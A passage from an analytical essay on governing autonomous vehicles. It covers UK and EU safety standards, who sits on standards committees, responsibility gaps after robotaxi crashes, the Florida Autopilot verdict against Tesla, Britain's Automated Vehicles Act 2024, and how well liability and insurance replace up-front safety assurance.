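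The UK government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but did not adopt one. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that small early fleets will not produce enough data to show whether they meet a target, that road statistics are unreliable in some areas, and that crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are sound reasons not to rely on a number at launch, but weaker reasons for having none later, when the government has to report every year on how safe the fleet has been.

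Officials will judge a vehicle by how it drives. They assume that if it drives as a careful and competent person would, the fleet will be about as safe as such people. A driving examiner makes the same assumption after watching a learner for about 40 minutes. This works reasonably well for people because someone who can handle a roundabout will almost certainly recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothes. Software that can handle the roundabout may still fail to recognise the pedestrian, so examiners will need to test it in many more situations than a human learner.

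The government asked ordinary people about the standard in six workshops. Participants moderately supported it, and liked it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Many found its wording ambiguous, and one suggested using the advanced driving test as a benchmark. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents favoured the standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Officials rejected a higher standard partly because it would go beyond the UN regulation and delay the expected benefits.

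The law firm CMS (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 9 September. The full framework should be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Driving software fits this description, but the Act exempts vehicles from nearly all of its direct duties. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A robotaxi developer in Europe therefore deals mainly with vehicle approval law, and the AI Act will affect it only through changes to that law.

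Standards have a larger role for the products that the Act covers directly. A company that follows an official European standard written for the Act can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The committees writing these standards missed their original deadline of April 2025, which was one reason for delaying the law. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

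Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Until there are suitable standards, they can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

### Who takes part

Good figures on committee membership are scarce because most standards bodies don't publish lists showing whom each expert works for. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent from civil society groups. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and membership doesn't show whose arguments prevailed, but an imbalance that large would be hard to dismiss.

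In 2019 eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, published a white paper called *Safety First for Automated Driving*. ISO turned it into a technical report the next year and later replaced that report with ISO/TS 5083. Many other experts revised the text along the way, but the industry had written the first draft, and a committee usually finds it easier to amend a draft than to start again.

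NHTSA's new project on performance requirements could repeat this pattern. Its partner, SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, is an affiliate of the engineering society SAE and convened an earlier group on automated vehicle safety with Ford, General Motors and Toyota, using what METRO Magazine (2019) called an "industry-managed" model. Because the project will inform a federal standard, NHTSA should publish the names of the project's members and reserve funded places for people who represent pedestrians, disabled travellers and emergency services.

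Companies know the most about the technology, and a committee without them would write rules nobody could follow. That justifies giving them many of the seats, but not letting them decide how much risk other people should bear. Independent experts can have interests too. Koopman wrote the first draft of UL 4600 while he was at Edge Case, a company that sells advice on safety cases.

Limits on each group's share of the votes help only if other groups fill the remaining seats. The EU helps fund organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment in European standards work. These organisations can comment on drafts but have no vote. At the UN forum only governments vote, and they have to answer to voters, including pedestrians. Representatives of carmakers and technology companies take part in the forum's discussions.

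### Paywalls, delay and overlap

The twelve parts of ISO 26262 cost well over 1,000 Swiss francs. A carmaker can easily afford that, but a parent who wants to know what standard a robotaxi meets is unlikely to pay it. Standards bodies say that sales fund their work and keep them independent of large donors, which is a reasonable argument for documents that only engineers use. The argument is much weaker for standards with legal force, because people should be able to read the law for free. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of EU law. Free access is possible, since UL lets people read UL 4600 online for free and IEEE gives away IEEE 7000.

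Standards also arrive late. Seven years passed between the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011 and the second in 2018. ISO/TS 5083 appeared in 2025, five years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. Some of the delay comes from answering objections, which is necessary for consensus, and commercial rivalry adds to it. The economist Timothy Simcoe (2012) studied the committee that writes internet standards and found that the median time from first draft to final text rose from 7 months to 15 between 1993 and 2003. He attributed much of the slowdown to growing commercial stakes.

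A standard that comes too early can also do harm, by fixing a method in place before anyone knows whether it works. UL has partly avoided this by revising UL 4600 often, publishing three editions between 2020 and 2023. For a new technology, a quick first edition with frequent corrections is probably better than a polished document published after the cars are on the road.

Standards from different bodies also overlap. A developer may have to follow ISO, IEEE, UL and British documents that define similar terms differently, and could choose whichever suits it best. The bodies have reduced some of this overlap. ISO has adopted IEEE 7000 and based its standard for describing operating conditions on a British one. Koopman and Widen report that the other automotive standards they know are in development will adopt at least some of ISO 26262's terms. Shared terms make the documents easier to use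 together, but they also spread any weakness in the original definitions.

### Companies that will not commit

In 2023 Koopman urged Congress to make automated-vehicle companies follow the safety standards that their own industry helped write. Many companies say that standards inform their work, which is much weaker than promising to conform. Their reluctance to make that promise is odd because the standards leave them so much freedom. A company that commits to UL 4600 can still choose its own level of risk. It mainly has to write down that choice, defend it and let an independent assessor examine the argument.

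Companies have some good reasons to hesitate before publicly promising to follow a safety standard. Parts of the older standards assume a human driver, and a young company may have a better method than the one in the standard. A public promise also creates legal exposure, because a lawyer can later present any small departure from the standard as negligence. Most of these problems would disappear if companies promised either to follow the standard or to publish their reasons for departing from it. UL 4600 already permits many departures if the developer records why.

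It is less certain how much a commitment would improve safety. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, with similar companies that didn't. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so the result is only a rough guide. The more immediate benefit is that a company committed to UL 4600 must have written down how many deaths it considers acceptable, and a regulator or an insurer can ask to see the number.

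## Who answers when harm is done

A company that writes down how many deaths it considers acceptable admits that it expects some. If its fleet meets a target of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and drives 200 million miles, it will kill one person on average, though nobody can say beforehand who will die or which mistake will cause the death. The victim's family will want to know who is to blame and who will compensate them.

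### Learning machines and lost control

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary objects. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. People who follow a machine's instructions can predict what it will do, so they answer for the results. The manufacturer answers if the machine departs from its specification. In both cases, the responsible party had control and knew enough to use it.

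Matthias argued that a machine that learns in use breaks this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower by trial and error, and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The building's owner did not tell it to do this. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the lift has since changed its own settings, and some errors are unavoidable when it learns this way. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to answer for the result. Society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

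His argument only partly fits a robotaxi. Companies generally train the software, test a particular version and then install it across the fleet, so the software doesn't change between releases. The engineers may not be able to predict a given decision, but they had the chance to test the software that made it. Matthias also dismissed statistics, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. That is true of a single ride, but a company decides on a release for the whole fleet, and the error rate matters a great deal to that decision.

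Burton and colleagues suggest that designers could regain some control if engineers, lawyers and people who know the streets discussed difficult cases in advance, such as whether a car may exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. They would compare their judgements with their moral principles and revise either until the two are consistent, a method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. If the car later does what they agreed on, it is fair to ask them to defend it. The method doesn't cover behaviour that nobody thought to discuss.

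### Many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to place even when every part of the system is easy to understand. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies a similar idea to technology, where people and components share the work and affect one another.

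A self-driving car might kill a pedestrian after one engineer chooses a cheaper sensor, another trains the software on too few pictures of rain, a manager cancels a test, and a remote assistant gives the car the wrong answer. Any one of the four could have prevented the death by doing a better job, but none controlled the outcome alone or knew what the other three had done. Each could truthfully say that the car would have been safe if the others had been careful.

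Dividing blame into shares doesn't work well. If four careless people each deserve a quarter of the blame, adding six more careless colleagues would reduce each share to a tenth. But an engineer who collected too few pictures of rain would have been just as careless in either case. It makes more sense to ask what each person was supposed to do and whether they did it.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), a later paper from the York group to which most of Burton's co-authors belonged, replaces the general question of who is responsible with statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". It also separates four meanings of "responsible": having a duty, causing something, being legally liable and being morally responsible. An AI system can be responsible for a death in the sense of causing it, but not in the legal or moral sense.

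Members of the group later used this approach to analyse the crash in Tempe. The backup driver was responsible for watching the road, and Uber's managers were responsible for checking that drivers did so. Both may have failed, and neither failure would excuse the other. A map like this doesn't show how much blame anyone deserves. It is probably most useful before a release, when a company can still assign any duty that nobody has.

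### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people often blame the human closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. She called this person a moral crumple zone. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

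Elish examined the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At the plant, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. On the aircraft, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In both cases the operators made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the systems that confused them.

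Two famous accidents can't show how often this happens, but a 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues gives the idea some support. They described crashes in which a person and a computer shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, but when both did, participants blamed the computer less than the person.

The only person convicted over the death in Tempe was Uber's backup driver. Arizona charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

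She only partly fits Elish's idea. She could have braked, and she knew that her job was to watch the road, so she met both conditions for blame. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly, and it had caught other drivers using their phones. The conviction was defensible, but it was less fair that a court examined her conduct closely while no court judged the company's.

### Judging the decision to release

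A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes. People still blame the driver, because the driver chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice.

The same reasoning applies to a company that releases a car knowing its safety is uncertain. Its leaders controlled the decision, because they could have waited. They also knew the evidence was incomplete, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. That point, which Matthias treats as separate, is the main one for a robotaxi. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that one is not necessarily a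 problem.

If people should judge a company on its decision to release a system, they should judge that decision on the evidence available at the time. Two companies that skip the same tests are equally reckless, even if only one company's system kills someone.

A careful company is a harder case. Suppose it tests thoroughly, follows every standard, publishes the residual risk and starts with a few cars. Over 200 million miles, its fleet kills one person, where human drivers would have killed more than two. The death can be traced to a choice the company made, but the choice was a good one. If so, nobody deserves blame for the death. The reply to Matthias doesn't close the responsibility gap here, but it does show why a gap can be acceptable.

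The company still owes the family more than an assurance that its fleet is safer than average. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel worse than a bystander would, and would think badly of him if he quickly got over it. A company can't feel regret, but it can explain what happened, pay compensation and check whether the car should behave differently.

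To count as careful, a company also has to do more than follow the standards, because the standards let it choose how much risk to accept. Even if it was not to blame for a first death, it may be to blame for a second, since by then it knows about the fault.

### The gap in compensation

Burton and colleagues also describe a liability gap, in which the injured person bears the loss because the usual grounds for a claim are missing.

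If a taxi driver negligently injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the driver's employer without showing that the employer did anything wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It applies only if the driver committed a tort, a civil wrong. Software cannot commit a tort because it is not a legal person, so if the company replaces the driver with software, the pedestrian loses this claim.

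The pedestrian can still try to show that the company chose or maintained the system carelessly, or that the manufacturer sold a defective product. Burton and colleagues explain why both are difficult under English law. A company that followed the manufacturer's guidance was probably not careless. The British statute on defective products dates from 1987 and may not cover software delivered over the internet. A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect appeared after the sale, or if nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge available at the time.

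This can reward a company for choosing the more dangerous option. Suppose a firm's drivers cause $10 million of injuries a year and the firm pays for all of them. Software would cause $12 million of injuries, but the victims could recover only $5 million. The firm saves $5 million by switching, while the public suffers $2 million more harm. (These figures are invented.)

Burton and colleagues propose treating the system as if it were an employee, but only to make its user liable for harm. A hospital would then have the same liability for a machine's mistake as for a doctor's, so it would have no legal reason to prefer either. The gap matters less for robotaxis, because the company that runs the cars often develops the software too. The European Union has instead adopted new product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly cover software.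 They also let a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. These rules will help people who sue manufacturers, but they don't restore the claim against the user.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that he had to supervise. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

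In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury ordered the company to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee, the driver, had already settled with the victims.

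Tesla's usual defence is to blame the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this worked in an earlier trial, where the driver had been drinking. In the Florida case, the plaintiffs had not been in the car. Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that the admitted carelessness of the driver, McGee, did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) adds that she dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, leaving those about Autopilot's design and its warnings.

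Some of the best evidence against Tesla came from the car's log. In a pre-trial order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) described an expert's finding that Autopilot had locked out the driver, McGee, 23 times in three months for ignoring its warnings. A lockout lasted only until the end of the drive, so he could pull over, restart the car and switch Autopilot on again. Autopilot had already locked him out once on the day of the crash. The expert argued that a week-long lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that a different rule would have changed the timing of earlier lockouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. The judge found Tesla's argument persuasive but left the question to the jury.

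Tesla's supporters have a good argument about the last few seconds before the crash. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features. They say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the safeguards the victims' lawyers wanted, including a camera to watch the driver and a limit on where Autopilot would work, were not standard at the time. Cadillac had sold a car with both since 2017. The Chamber represents companies that would benefit if Tesla won.

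The argument about 2019 technology is weaker for the lockout, which Tesla could have extended to a week without new hardware. Tesla also had data showing that drivers like McGee were not paying attention. It therefore seems reasonable to hold Tesla partly responsible even if McGee deserves most of the blame, though it is much harder to explain why its share should have been 33 per cent.

Judge Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensation. The cap would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

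### Britain's 2024 Act

The jury in Florida had to divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer six years after the crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides most of it in advance. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, an authorised company answers to the regulator. A licensed operator also has duties on journeys where nobody in the car has to be ready to drive.

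The person in the seat keeps some responsibilities, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. They also have to take over if the car signals them to. The Act requires the car to give them enough time, but someone who has been watching a film may need longer to understand the traffic than the designers expected. If the car crashes just after the handover, the nearest human could again be blamed.

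The government can fine the company, order it to correct the fault or withdraw its authorisation, but it won't prosecute the company for careless driving as it would a human driver. A bereaved family might find that unsatisfying, especially if the fine is small. But losing an authorisation can cost a company far more than a fine, as it did for Cruise. Misleading the authorities about safety is also an offence, and the penalty is heavier if someone is killed or seriously injured.

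Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. Burton and colleagues consider this a good result for road accidents but an ad hoc one, because a patient injured by a hospital's autonomous system has no similar right.

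### The reasonable driver

The US has no equivalent law, and Koopman and Widen describe what could happen without one. In their example, a passenger is asleep in a car whose manufacturer has told customers they can nap. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing, and the police arrest the passenger.

Koopman and Widen propose holding the computer driver to the same standard as a person and making the manufacturer responsible for its driving. A court would ask what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done in the same situation. The manufacturer would be liable for the car's driving only if it was worse than that. Running a red light is normally negligent for a person, so it would be for the computer too.

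Product liability concerns the product's design. Florida courts use two tests, which the Chamber's brief sets out. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Applying the second test to driving software may require experts to study the code and the training data. A pedestrian with $60,000 of injuries can't sensibly spend $300,000 on experts, but could probably afford to show a court a video of the car running a red light.

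| Crash | Reasonable-driver rule | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| The car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian | The manufacturer pays | The victim has to show that the design was defective |
| A child runs out, and the car brakes as well as an attentive person could | The manufacturer pays nothing | The manufacturer may pay if a cheap extra sensor would have prevented the crash |
| The brakes fail without warning | The manufacturer pays nothing, because a careful driver could not have stopped either | The manufacturer may pay for a faulty part |
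| The car stops dead for a shadow, and the car behind hits it | The manufacturer may pay a share, because a careful person would have kept going | The victim has to trace the false alarm to a defect |

Neither product liability nor ordinary negligence covers every case well, which is a good reason to have both. Koopman and Widen want product liability to remain available, with negligence as a cheaper option for simple crashes. The German Ethics Commission had preferred to rely on product liability.

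Koopman and Widen argue that a company should be held liable for a negligent crash even if its fleet saves lives overall, just as courts don't excuse a person's drunken crash because of 40 years of safe driving. A safer fleet will also have fewer negligent crashes to pay for.

A company whose autonomous fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do might still pay more in total than the drivers it replaces, because many drivers carry little insurance. Suppose human drivers negligently injure 1,000 people and pay them an average of $50,000 each, or $50 million in total. A fleet that injures only 500 people but pays them $200,000 each will pay $100 million. The company could fairly complain of unequal treatment. But if the injuries do cost $200,000 each, victims of human drivers are getting too little, and it would be better to require those drivers to carry more insurance.

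### Whether liability can replace assurance

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they might test their cars properly without a regulator checking first. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 when this should work. Liability has an advantage if companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and it saves the expense of inspecting every company. Rules set in advance are better if a company could not afford to pay for the harm or might never be sued.

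Although robotaxi companies know more than their regulators, deaths are too rare at first to affect their calculations much. Suppose a new fleet will drive 5 million miles in its first year, and $30 million of extra testing would reduce its death rate from 3 to 1 per 100 million miles. The tests would prevent an average of 0.1 deaths that year. If each death costs the company $8 million, the tests would save it only $800,000. Injury claims might double that. To justify the tests by the deaths alone, each death would have to cost the company $300 million, more than the whole Florida award.

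If the fleet later drives 500 million miles a year, the same tests would prevent ten deaths and save $80 million annually. A company that thinks only about claims therefore has a reason to do the tests before it expands, but much less reason to do them before it first removes the supervisor. As a result, liability gives the least protection to the people near the first cars.

Some companies could not pay for a disaster. A faulty update that kills 30 people would cost $240 million at $8 million a death, but California only requires companies to show they can pay $5 million. If a start-up has $20 million and no further insurance, its owners lose the same amount whether the update kills three people or 30. The problem would be worse if a frontier AI developer's system caused a catastrophe, since no company could compensate thousands of victims.

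Requiring much more insurance would help, because an insurer with $240 million at stake would want to read the safety case before agreeing to cover the fleet. But the insurer would struggle to set a fair price. Swiss Re, itself an insurer, counted only two bodily injury claims in its study of Waymo's cars, as Jang notes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. With so few claims to go on, the insurer would have to rely on the same tests and arguments as a regulator.

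Companies also escape some claims, because victims may not know that software contributed to a crash or be able to afford a lawsuit. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for this. If a company pays for only one in five of the harms it causes, each payment should be five times the harm. The Florida award was 5.7 times the compensation, which would be about right if Tesla paid for roughly one in six such harms. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the jury did not calculate its award this way. The business groups are right that unpredictable awards could discourage useful safety features. But if punitive damages were limited to three times the compensation, a company would pay at most four times the harm, which is too little if it escapes more than three claims in four.

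### Settlements and secrecy

Most cases never reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026)). The terms are confidential (凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)). The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and had let the family pursue claims over Elon Musk's public statements, so a trial would probably have examined both in detail. In June, Tesla had also settled a case over a pedestrian's death.

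Families have good reasons to settle, since they get money soon and avoid years of litigation. The Florida victims are still waiting for an appeals court to rule more than seven years after their crash. But when a case settles, the evidence may never become public, so other companies' engineers and the next family with a similar case can't learn from it.

Lawsuits sometimes uncover dangers that regulators have missed. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after the ignition switch in her General Motors car slipped out of position. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer found that the company had changed the switch in later cars without changing its part number. General Motors settled with the family confidentially in September 2013 and began recalling cars the following February. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

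A court could let the parties keep the amount of a settlement secret but require them to disclose any safety information. Since 1990, Florida has refused to enforce agreements that conceal a public hazard, although someone still has to recognise the hazard and challenge the agreement. Britain's 2024 Act relies less on the parties because it provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents involving automated vehicles and publish their findings, without assigning blame. A family could then settle privately, and engineers at other companies could still read about what had gone wrong.
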